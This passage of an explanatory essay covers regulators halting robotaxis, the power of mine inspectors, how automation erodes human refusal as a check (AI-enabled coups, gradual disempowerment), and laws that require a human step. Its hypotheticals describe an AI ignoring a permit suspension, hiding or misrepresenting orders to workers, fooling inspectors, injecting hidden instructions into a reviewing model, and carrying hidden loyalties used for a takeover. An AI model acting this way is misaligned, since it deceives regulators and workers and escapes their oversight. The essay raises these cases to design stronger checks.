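California now requires more data, but its rules would still leave a gap if the same thing happened again. Each car must have a recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, whereas the Cruise car made its worst decision afterwards. The department can request later footage, as it did in 2023, though someone first has to tell it that there is relevant footage to request.

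### Waymo's second freeway stop

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and that month Waymo stopped using freeways. In June it filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. Such a recall usually means a software update and doesn't by itself take the cars off the road. NHTSA said the software sometimes failed to detect closure signs and sometimes prioritized avoiding other hazards (The American Bazaar, 2026). Freeway rides resumed in late July.

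On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars were an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered areas where workers and equipment were present.

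The department took six days this time instead of 22. Highway patrol officers were at one of the scenes and a clip of the incident had spread online, so nobody had to uncover missing video. The department also had a more precise tool, so Waymo kept its surface-street service, which carries more than half a million trips a week. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the new rules let the department limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions. In August 2023, before the dragging, the department had asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise had agreed, but the department can now order such a cut. A regulator that can impose smaller penalties will probably use them earlier than one whose main option is to shut a company down.

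The return to freeways in July is more worrying. Waymo had paused, changed its software and filed a recall, and within about three months its cars were driving into work zones again. The rules partly explain how a poor fix can pass review. The department can lift a restriction only once it is satisfied that the company has addressed the problem, but the evidence it considers is mostly the company's data. A small agency can't easily repeat millions of miles of testing. It may consult outside experts when a company applies to expand its permit, which helps if the experts see more than the company's summary.

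Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, such as Phoenix, where California has no authority. Cruise had done the same in 2023. Both companies wanted other regulators and the public to trust them, so one state's order had a national effect. A company with less to lose, or an AI that doesn't care what people think of it, might do only what the order requires.

### The permit freeze in China

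On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Police attributed the stoppage to a system fault and reported no injuries. One passenger said the car kept cutting off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Apollo Go suspended its service across the city the next day.

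Two weeks later three ministries told local governments to carry out safety reviews. They also stopped issuing new permits nationwide, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The freeze kept every robotaxi company from adding cars, starting new tests or moving into new cities, but cars that already had permits could keep driving. Apollo Go's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were running normally. Permits gradually began to return after a review ended in late June, and by early August people in some outer districts of Wuhan could hail an Apollo Go car again. But a month later Baidu had still not explained what caused the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

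| Case | Problem | First official or company stop | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian | After 22 days | All driverless cars in California |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars entered closed work zones | After 6 days | Driverless freeway driving in California |
| Apollo Go, March 2026 | More than 100 cars stalled | After 1 day | Service in Wuhan; later, new permits nationwide |

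The advantage of the Chinese approach is that an industry-wide review can find a weakness shared by several companies, such as dependence on a remote server, before a second company has an outage. The disadvantage is that companies with good records also have to wait, and a freeze on new permits doesn't remove dangerous cars already on the road. Regulators can also use this power for reasons other than safety. Chinese regulators had also frozen permits in late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work.

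The Wuhan cars caused harm by stopping. An order to halt a machine can be dangerous if nobody has planned where it should halt, and a chemical reactor that loses its cooling halfway through a batch is more dangerous than a stranded taxi. California has a narrower tool for emergencies, which lets fire and police officials mark off an area electronically. The company must then direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

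### Inspectors who can empty a mine

Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, US federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year without warning, so they can find dangers without waiting for a report. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix it. The law defines imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can fix it. The order stands until an inspector decides the danger is over. The mine's operator can contest it before a commission independent of the inspectors' agency, and anyone who knowingly defies it risks up to a year in prison.

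The Act also requires the company to pay miners sent home under the order for the rest of their shift, even if the order is overturned on appeal, whereas the two men at Whirlpool lost their pay. A miner who suspects an imminent danger can ask for an immediate inspection.

Workers at the paint-ingredient plant have no such inspector. OSHA, which covers most other American workplaces, generally can't close a workplace on its own authority. Its inspector can warn the employer and the workers of an imminent danger, but the agency then has to ask a federal judge for an order. There may not be time for that if a reactor runs away, so the operator's right to shut it down matters more at the plant than it would in a mine.

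Even the mine inspector's power depends on seeing the real conditions. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Inspectors had ordered miners out of parts of the mine dozens of times in the previous year. Federal investigators later found that the operator had kept two sets of books and recorded some hazards only in the set that inspectors didn't normally read. Guards at the gate also warned people underground by radio when an inspector arrived. An AI that ran a mine's records, radios and ventilation could deceive inspectors much more effectively, for example by improving the airflow in whichever tunnel an inspector was walking towards.

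### When the operator doesn't ask for permission

Cruise and Waymo had applied for permits and wanted to keep them. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had no permit when it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco on 14 December 2016. It argued that it did not need one, because an employee sat behind the wheel and the cars were no more autonomous than others on sale. The DMV disagreed. Because there was no permit to revoke, it revoked the registrations of the 16 cars a week later, which made it illegal to drive them on public roads at all.

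Uber complied and trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. California had enforced its law successfully, but the testing had continued in Arizona under looser rules. California's stricter conditions would have required Uber to prove more before testing, though they might not have prevented the crash.

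In September 2026, Bode of the blog Techdirt described an NHTSA investigation into whether Tesla had put its Cybercab taxis on the road in Austin without going through the federal exemption process. Federal law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, so a new model can go on the road without NHTSA's approval. The agency may not learn that a company has skipped a step until the cars are already carrying people.

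A permit system reaches only those who need a permit or admit that they do. An AI with harmful aims could look for activities that no permit covers, much as a buyer looks for the least careful distributor. Some of these might be so new that no legislator has thought of them.

### When the AI ignores the order

Suppose the environmental agency suspends the permit at the paint-ingredient plant and the AI that runs the plant ignores the suspension. The suspension doesn't physically stop anything, so the reactor stays hot and the software keeps ordering solvent and writing work orders.

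Suspending the permit has changed the position of the people around the plant, though. The control-room operator now risks prosecution if she keeps the reactor running. The distributor has a simple reason to refuse the next order, the insurer may have grounds to stop covering the site, and police can stand at the gate. In the earlier model, a worker stopped 12 per cent of harmful plans. If he knows that the agency has suspended the permit, he no longer has to notice a problem or judge it harmful. Setting the chances of his doing each to 1 raises the figure to 40 per cent, even if he is no braver and no harder to replace. The figure should rise further because his replacement would also be breaking the law.

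The regulator's order also gives people who are afraid to refuse alone a reason to think that others will probably refuse too. Soldiers in Seoul had a similar signal when the National Assembly voted to end martial law.

This safeguard depends on people hearing about the order. The DMV sent the Cruise order by post to the company's address on file. Waymo's restriction took effect on 11 November, but the public learned of it only on 17 November. If the DMV suspends or restricts a permit, the manufacturer has to notify the owners of the affected cars. That is reasonable when the manufacturer is honest, but a company whose AI handles its post and staff messages might never pass the news on. The AI could also tell workers that the company has appealed and that the order is on hold until the hearing. Even a well-informed worker might believe this, because California's slow route can delay an order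 this way.

Under mining law, one copy of the order goes on a notice board at the mine and another goes to the miners' representative. For a plant run by an AI, the agency could add a telephone number, answered by a person, that workers and suppliers could call to check whether the permit is currently valid. The agency could also publish suspensions in a form that other companies' software can read, to reach automated suppliers that wouldn't see the notice board.

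How much revocation achieves also depends on why the AI is misbehaving. If it has made an error, the owner will normally want to comply, and can correct the system or switch it off himself. If it is pursuing its own goals, the owner is still on the agency's side but may have lost control, so the agency needs help from staff, suppliers and the police. An owner with harmful aims is in some ways the hardest case, because he can pay people to keep working, hire a lawyer to contest the order and apply for a new permit through another company. But unlike an AI, he can be imprisoned, so the threat of prosecution has some force.

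Most existing permits also cover one activity at one company, so an AI that loses a taxi permit could still run a warehouse. Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous AI models themselves. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. None of the three was law on 4 December 2026 (Transformer, December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

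### Agencies that use AI to review permits

Officials who can refuse or revoke permits increasingly have software to help them review documents. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the city and county adopted a program from the Australian company Archistar that checks house plans against building and zoning codes. The US Department of Energy's PermitAI project, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, develops tools for searching past environmental reviews and sorting public comments. In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration gave its staff a language-model assistant called Elsa, partly to speed up scientific reviews and choose sites to inspect. The following month, employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist, and the agency's leaders replied that staff didn't have to use it.

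Applicants are automating too. Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2025 that they were building a tool to draft the engineering and safety reports that nuclear companies submit for permits, with people checking the result. Mona, the AI café manager, drew the sketch for a seating permit.

Most of this work is tedious, and faster permits help people such as a family waiting to rebuild a house. An official who no longer has to look for missing pages has more time for difficult questions, if her managers let her keep that time. Whether the software makes the check stronger or weaker depends largely on where in the process it is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official who reads every application catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, and that a program catches 90 per cent. If the official reads only what the program flags, together they catch 0.9 × 0.8,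 or 72 per cent, which is fewer than the official would catch alone. If both examine every application independently and either can stop it, they catch 1 − (0.1 × 0.2), or 98 per cent. However, agencies usually buy the software to save labour, which the second arrangement doesn't do.

The 98 per cent figure also depends on the program and the official missing different things. If the official reads the program's summary first, she may miss whatever it missed. If one model drafts the application and a similar model reviews it, the second will probably miss the same flaws in an argument as the first. An applicant could also hide instructions to the reviewing model in the document, as a buyer might with an automated order desk.

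Homeowners in Los Angeles can run the Archistar check themselves before they apply. This is useful and mostly harmless, because the building code is public and a plan that satisfies it is usually decent. Letting applicants check in advance would be riskier for a permit that depends on whether an explanation is plausible. An AI could rewrite its account of why a plant needs a certain solvent until the agency's program accepted it, and the official would see only the version that passed.

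Inspections are harder to fool in this way because an inspector has to see the site in person. An agency that saves time on paperwork could spend it on more visits, and could choose some sites at random so that applicants can't learn what triggers an inspection.

California's rules for driverless cars also require whoever completes a report for a deployment application to sign it under penalty of perjury. A manager who could be prosecuted for a false statement has a good reason to read a safety report before signing it. But if an AI wrote the report overnight and it is several hundred pages long, he may have to take most of it on trust.

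## What happens when machines replace the people who could refuse

A manager can refuse to sign a false safety report only while somebody needs his signature. Likewise, once a robot can weld pipes at a paint-ingredient plant, the pipe fitter can still object, but the work can go ahead without him.

Several writers on AI have made a general argument out of this, which runs in four steps:

1. Governments and companies need large numbers of people to carry out their plans.
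2. Those people can therefore stop a plan by refusing to work on it.
3. AI systems and robots will become able to do their work.
4. When that happens, people lose this power unless something else takes its place.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard briefly argued that military AI could enable a small group to rule humanity by force "without needing the cooperation of citizen soldiers". He considered this a greater long-run risk than weapons that kill the wrong people by mistake. He added that an AI designed to act on the values of people in general would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite. But he pointed out that planners judge threats by what others could do as well as what they intend. A robot army able to seize the government would therefore be a threat even under leaders who had no plan to use it that way.

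### Soldiers and officials loyal to one person

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a leader could deliberately replace the people who might refuse him. They argue that even a dictator has to keep soldiers, civil servants and workers on his side, which spreads power through society. A leader would not have to win over machines that their developers had built to be loyal to him. The scenario involves AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 they described this as far beyond existing AI.

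In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work without AI. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most want to be on the winning side. The plotters mainly need to convince everyone that they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy important buildings. They may also call the senior officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer has reason to believe that the others are in on it.

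A minority can take over an army even if most of its members dislike them. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of the forces would be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing. In the United States, a president would struggle to find even that 10 per cent, because soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. But if robots made up a tenth of the army, their loyalty would depend on their programming.

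Forethought describes three ways someone could seize power when machines replace the people who could refuse to help. The simplest is for a leader to openly demand loyalty from AI systems. In one of its scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country, and the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. A company executive could instead have AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI, which then passes the army's security tests. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack military systems or design new weapons.

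Training the robots to obey the law would help, but somebody could still deceive them. Forethought notes that AI systems will usually have less context than people and be easier to fool, for example with false information about recent events. A soldier can phone his sister to ask whether there is really a rebellion in the capital, while a robot's only source of information may be the general who wants it to fire.

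Machines could also help a new ruler stay in power. Davidson says the leaders of a military coup in Ghana handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was widespread and the country could not function well without people's cooperation. With capable enough AI, a ruler could replace the people who stopped cooperating. He could eventually also replace his own allies, whom he would otherwise have to keep happy.

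A ruler may be wrong about whom the machines obey. Davidson considers a president who believes his robot army is loyal to him when it secretly has its own goals. The president stages his coup, and the AI later removes him. Unreliable AI therefore deters only plotters who know it is unreliable.

### Competition that nobody planned

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose the same power even if nobody plots to take it. Suppose two companies make the paint ingredient. One has an engineer check every change to the process, while the other lets its AI approve changes and brings out new products a month sooner. If customers can't tell the difference, the careful company loses orders until it drops the check or closes, even though nobody has tried to get rid of a person who might refuse.

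Employers have several reasons to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay social security contributions for people and follow rules to protect their safety, but they have few similar obligations for AI. Students avoid professions that they expect machines to take over, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

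Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues add a motive that has little to do with efficiency, which is that AI systems a government can control don't build up their own power bases or challenge orders out of personal conviction. Replacing officials with such systems may therefore appeal to a leader, but it should worry the public because it removes people who could resist that leader.

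Automation also gives no one an obvious moment to refuse. A fitter can decline an order to do something harmful, but when his job is automated he usually gets a redundancy notice, and rejecting it doesn't keep him employed. Each replacement may be legal and even sensible. An engineer who would never help with a coup might install software that makes her colleagues' consent unnecessary, because she sees it only as a faster approval process.

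### Atrocities that depended on people

One objection to the argument that needing people gives them a veto is that people often comply. The genocides of the twentieth century needed soldiers, clerks and drivers, and enough of them did what they were told. The Chinese leadership needed an army in 1989 and found officers to replace the general who refused. Machines that always comply may therefore make less difference than the argument suggests.

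Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while depending entirely on human beings. But they argue that people still kept some influence over those societies, which eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Automation could remove even that limit.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim more modest. On this account, a regime's need for people limits how far it can go and how long it can last, but it can kill millions before it reaches that limit. The protection is also uneven. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits its security forces from. A minority that supplies few soldiers or police already has little of this protection, and automation would put the majority in much the same position.

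A refusal can matter even when someone else carries out the order. Forethought cites the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that same evening. But the public learned of the refusals and was furious, and within days Nixon agreed to hand over tapes he had been withholding. He resigned the following August.

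Replacing people with software can also remove a warning to everyone else, which the four-step argument leaves out. If software had held Richardson's post and complied, there would have been no resignation to report. If it had refused, Nixon's staff could perhaps have changed the software's instructions and tried again before anyone outside the building knew.

### Fewer people with more power each

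Automation rarely removes everyone from a job at once, and the people who remain may become harder to do without. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, criticises the assumption that military machines will just replace people. New technology also raises the value of whatever complements it. Computers replaced clerks who did arithmetic but created work for programmers, technicians and teachers.

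The article cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only after people have repaired it in use. The navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam, computer trucks had debugging notes on their walls. A robot army might need such people too. If a thousand drones could not fly without one programmer, that programmer would have far more power to obstruct an order than any one of the soldiers the drones replaced.

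The article, written in the early days of ChatGPT, also includes a joke that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away. The joke looks less convincing now that Maven has helped American commanders choose targets in Iran. But the strike on the school in Minab, which relied on outdated records, supports the article's other point, that AI in war depends on information that people have to maintain.

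Whether having a few indispensable people is safer than having many depends on how much more willing they are to refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs the commanders of ten military units, and that each independently refuses with probability 0.3. The chance that all ten comply is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose that machines which always comply take over seven of the units:

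| Units under human command | Each commander refuses with probability | Coup goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3% |

To keep the risk of a coup the same, the three remaining commanders would each have to be more than twice as likely to refuse. They might be, since each knows that a refusal would probably stop the coup. But a leader can find three loyal commanders more easily than ten, pay them better and watch them more closely. Similarly, Tesla could afford to buy out the last of its Swedish strikers partly because so few were left.

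The extra power may also be temporary. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, machines take over one task after another, and wages rise at first but collapse before the machines have taken over everything. If people's bargaining power follows their wages, it will look strongest shortly before they lose it. Workers whose pay rises every year have little reason to demand protection against becoming unnecessary.

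### Courts, voters and rivals

People have sources of power over governments and companies besides their work. Courts can overrule a president, voters can remove him, and companies and other countries can resist him. These limits might survive even if nobody needed human labour.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can corrupt as well as restrain one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence the law and public attitudes. They also warn that using one institution to repair another can move the problem instead of solving it. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them for taxes.

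Many institutions also act through the people whom machines would replace. A judge who rules against a president needs officials to carry out the ruling. When the environmental agency suspends the paint-ingredient plant's permit, it relies on the operator, the distributor and the police. Even with people in these jobs, a determined leader can weaken institutions over time. Davidson cites Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state. In this kind of takeover, he explains, the head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists. With loyal machines, such a leader would need to find fewer loyal people.

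A rival with its own machines is in a stronger position than a judge. Forethought thinks that several AI developers of similar ability are much safer than one, partly because their systems could monitor each other wherever the stakes are high. That check would work without human labour, but it depends on real rivals, and Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise. Hibbard thought that competition between very capable systems serving different owners could hurt the people caught up in it, while a single system would have absolute power and tempt people to abuse it.

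Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate how a state that needs its citizens less can become less responsive to them. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already an established democracy when companies found oil off its coast in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens. But the Norwegian government still needed Norwegians to run the oil industry, staff the ministries and serve in the army, so Norway can't show what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

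### When machines could do the physical work

The argument also assumes that machines will be able to do the work, and the hardest test of this is self-sufficient AI, which would need no people at all. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra thinks it will probably arrive within ten years, whereas Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never arrives. They differ on four practical problems:

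| Problem | Lee's view | Cotra's view |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Robots lack the touch and fine control of human hands | Robots' "brains" probably hold them back more than their bodies |
| Repair | Robots wear out quickly, while a body works for decades and heals | Robots will spread along with better automation of factories and repair |
| Unwritten knowledge | Much of what workers know is in no textbook | Companies will train AI on it, or AI will learn by trial and error |
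| Scale | Going from a good prototype to 100 million robots takes 10 to 20 years | Production could grow along a steady trend, as it did for solar panels |

The disagreement about hands affects how suddenly robots could replace fitters. Lee says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force. If hands are the main obstacle, engineers will have to develop better ones before robots can replace fitters. If Cotra is right that the main obstacle is intelligence, a software update could make existing robots much more useful within weeks. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

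Lee's emphasis on repair makes sense given how many technicians a large robot fleet could need. A million robots that each break down once a week need about 143,000 repairs a day. If a technician can do five a day, that takes nearly 29,000 technicians. If each robot breaks down only once a year, about 550 are enough. More reliable robots therefore reduce the number of people who could stop the whole fleet by refusing to repair it.

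Lee's example of unwritten knowledge is the computer chip industry. He thinks that if all its employees disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to teach AI systems those jobs, because demand for AI chips exceeds supply. Lee doubts replacing the workers would make the factories much faster, and suspects most of the routine work is already automated.

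On scale, Lee points to Starship, whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

Humanoid robots are still rare. Cotra roughly estimates that companies produce thousands or tens of thousands, and the research firm Omdia estimated that they shipped about 13,000 in 2025. If production doubled every year from that level and no robot ever broke, the world would have 100 million of them after 13 years of production. If it tripled every year, it would take nine. Whether the world gets there within Cotra's ten years therefore depends on fairly small differences in the growth rate. Forethought cites an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid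 costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

Less versatile robots are much more common. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, most of which do a narrow range of tasks in one place. A few factories run with almost no staff. For years, robots at the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc have built other robots, unattended for up to 30 days at a time. People still design the products and fix what breaks. Lee expects this pattern to last, with machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person doing the rest. He would take a rapid rise in general-purpose humanoids as a sign that he is wrong.

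Cotra also thinks that AI might skip ordinary robots, because a system far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks such machines could take decades to develop. This is the hardest part of Cotra's forecast to assess because nobody can test it by counting robots. The history of robotics gives more support to Lee's caution, but it mostly concerns machines much less intelligent than the ones Cotra has in mind.

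### Enough willing people

Human refusal may stop working as a safeguard before AI systems can do without people altogether. To get around refusals, an AI only has to need fewer people than it can persuade, pay, deceive or force to work for it.

The people who could refuse could be replaced once an AI can direct others through cameras and earpieces. The replacements would need little training, because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything that people can at a reasonable cost, though he hopes that people wouldn't put up with it.

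The evidence so far gives limited support to the hope that people would refuse to work for an AI. The baristas at the Stockholm café seem to like working for one, and the typical job on RentAHuman, where AI agents hire people, attracted 29 applicants. Making coffee for an AI manager is very different from serving an AI that has taken over a country, but the change might come gradually, with decent pay and no announcement of a takeover.

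Whether people could stop an AI by refusing to help depends heavily on how many of them it would need. Cotra asks whether a thousand people, or perhaps several thousand, might be enough to do what the robots can't. Lee thinks the scattered jobs that robots can't quite do alone would take tens of millions of people. The world has roughly 3.7 billion workers. If the AI needed 30 million of them, it would have to win over about 1 in 120. If it needed 10,000, it would have to win over only about 3 in a million, and no plausible level of public opposition could bring the number of willing people below that.

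Lee's scattered jobs would make refusal more effective than these averages suggest. Suppose the AI depends on 1,000 sites, each with 20 local people who could do the necessary work, and each person independently refuses with probability 0.9. The chance that all 20 people at a site refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so around 120 sites would have nobody willing to do the work. If those included the only source of an essential material, the AI would lose that supply even though about 2,000 people elsewhere were willing to help. To restore it, the AI would have to move some of them there, train them and keep the local people from interfering.

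This protection weakens quickly as people become less likely to refuse. If each person refused with probability 0.7, only about one site in the thousand would have nobody willing to do the work. Force or deception would lower the refusal rate further. A power station mechanic who doesn't know whom the electricity serves, for example, has no reason to refuse an ordinary repair.

Cotra wants researchers to map the whole process of producing AI and count how many people it still depends on. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions. She thinks the danger changes once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of defectors or coerced workers could then be enough to sustain the systems. Such a count would also have to record where the people are and how long others would take to learn their jobs. Chip engineers with rare skills are a much stronger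 check than the same number of people who carry boxes, because they are harder to replace.

A coup could succeed well before that point. The robots would only have to hold a capital city for a few days while everyone else waited to see who had won. They wouldn't have to mine metals or make their own chips, and human mechanics who had never supported the coup might keep repairing them afterwards because the new government paid their wages. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

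People in a workplace can lose their veto one job at a time. Software can already do much of the ordering at the paint-ingredient plant and some of its permit paperwork. The engineer who checks process changes may be replaced next, since she works mainly with documents and calculations. The fitter will probably keep his job longer, because welding in a cramped space would take a dexterous robot. But the engineer could see the whole plan, while the fitter sees a pipe and a work order, or perhaps only the next step if his instructions come through an earpiece.

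## Ways to keep the checks working

Once software can approve changes at the paint-ingredient plant, the owner may keep his engineer only if a law or contract requires it. Legislators, unions and researchers have proposed such requirements, along with several other ways to preserve human checks. A check works only if somebody notices a problem, judges it harmful, acts and can't be bypassed. Most of the proposals help with only one or two of these conditions.

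### Laws that require a human step

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override decisions when necessary. They must also be able to interrupt the system. The article's text, on activemind.legal, mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". Halting safely would matter for a reactor halfway through a batch.

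Article 14 mainly makes it easier for people to intervene. It does less to help them notice problems, because knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings about an algorithm's limitations had limited effect. For facial recognition and similar systems, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. That should help if the two people do work separately, but nurses in one hospital study almost never did.

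The high-risk duties haven't started yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing them took effect six days before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and lifts, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The list includes recruitment, so an AI manager like Mona, which interviewed baristas in Stockholm, would probably count as high-risk. An AI that only orders solvent probably wouldn't. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

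IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about an AI once somebody looks over its work. Michigan's experience supports the complaint. The state used a program to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't answer a questionnaire. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong when no human was involved, and 44 per cent were still wrong when a human had reviewed them. Human review seems to have helped a lot, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

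### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues think legislators often add a person to an automated system without deciding what the person is for. They call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators who make this mistake assume that combining a person with a machine will give the strengths of both, but it can give the weaknesses of both.

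In 2017, for example, the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain switched an unreliable new navigation system to manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was too small for them to spot the mistake. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The navy charged the captain with homicide, although the design of the system had contributed to the accident.

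Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might have, and only some of them involve stopping anything:

| Role | Purpose | Can the person stop a harmful plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the circumstances | Yes, with authority to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or shut down in an emergency | Yes, if the override works |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Perhaps only delay it |
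| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Not necessarily |
| Dignitary | Treat people as more than data | Not necessarily |
| Accountability | Give the public someone to hold responsible | Not necessarily |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Not necessarily |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Not necessarily |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Usually not |

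If a law only requires a human to be involved, a company can comply by hiring someone to sign forms and take the blame. An engineer who is there to correct errors needs the sensor data, enough time and the right to say no, none of which is needed to take the blame. An undefined role is also hard to test, because inspectors don't know what to measure. Crootof and colleagues criticise the 2021 draft of the AI Act for combining two aims, preventing accidents and protecting dignity, without saying which the overseer should serve.

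They regard American rail and nuclear regulation as better models. For systems that can stop a train automatically, the rail rules require designers to give the operator something active to do, enough warning before she must act, and feedback on what the automation is doing and why. Companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with experience. A similar rule for the paint-ingredient plant could define the engineer's job as catching unsafe changes. Inspectors could then submit faulty change requests and count how many she catches.

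Rules this detailed are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be worthwhile where nobody's life is at stake. Human review also slows useful work. If each change takes ten minutes to check, sixty changes a day take ten hours, so the plant needs a second engineer. The plant could limit review to hazardous changes, but then somebody other than the AI would have to decide which changes are hazardous.

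### Four kinds of American bill

In the United States, human-in-the-loop laws are mostly coming from the states. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, sorts the laws and bills into four groups. They differ in which part of a check they would strengthen:

| Kind of bill | Example | Condition it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | A 2025 Virginia law requires some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions | None reliably |
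| Worker in command | California's SB 1011 would let workers in critical infrastructure override an AI | Acting |
| More weight for human evaluation | California's SB 947 would make a reviewer gather independent evidence before an employment decision | Noticing and judging |
| Protected tasks | Illinois's SB 3702 would bar AI from doing nursing assessments | Not being bypassed |

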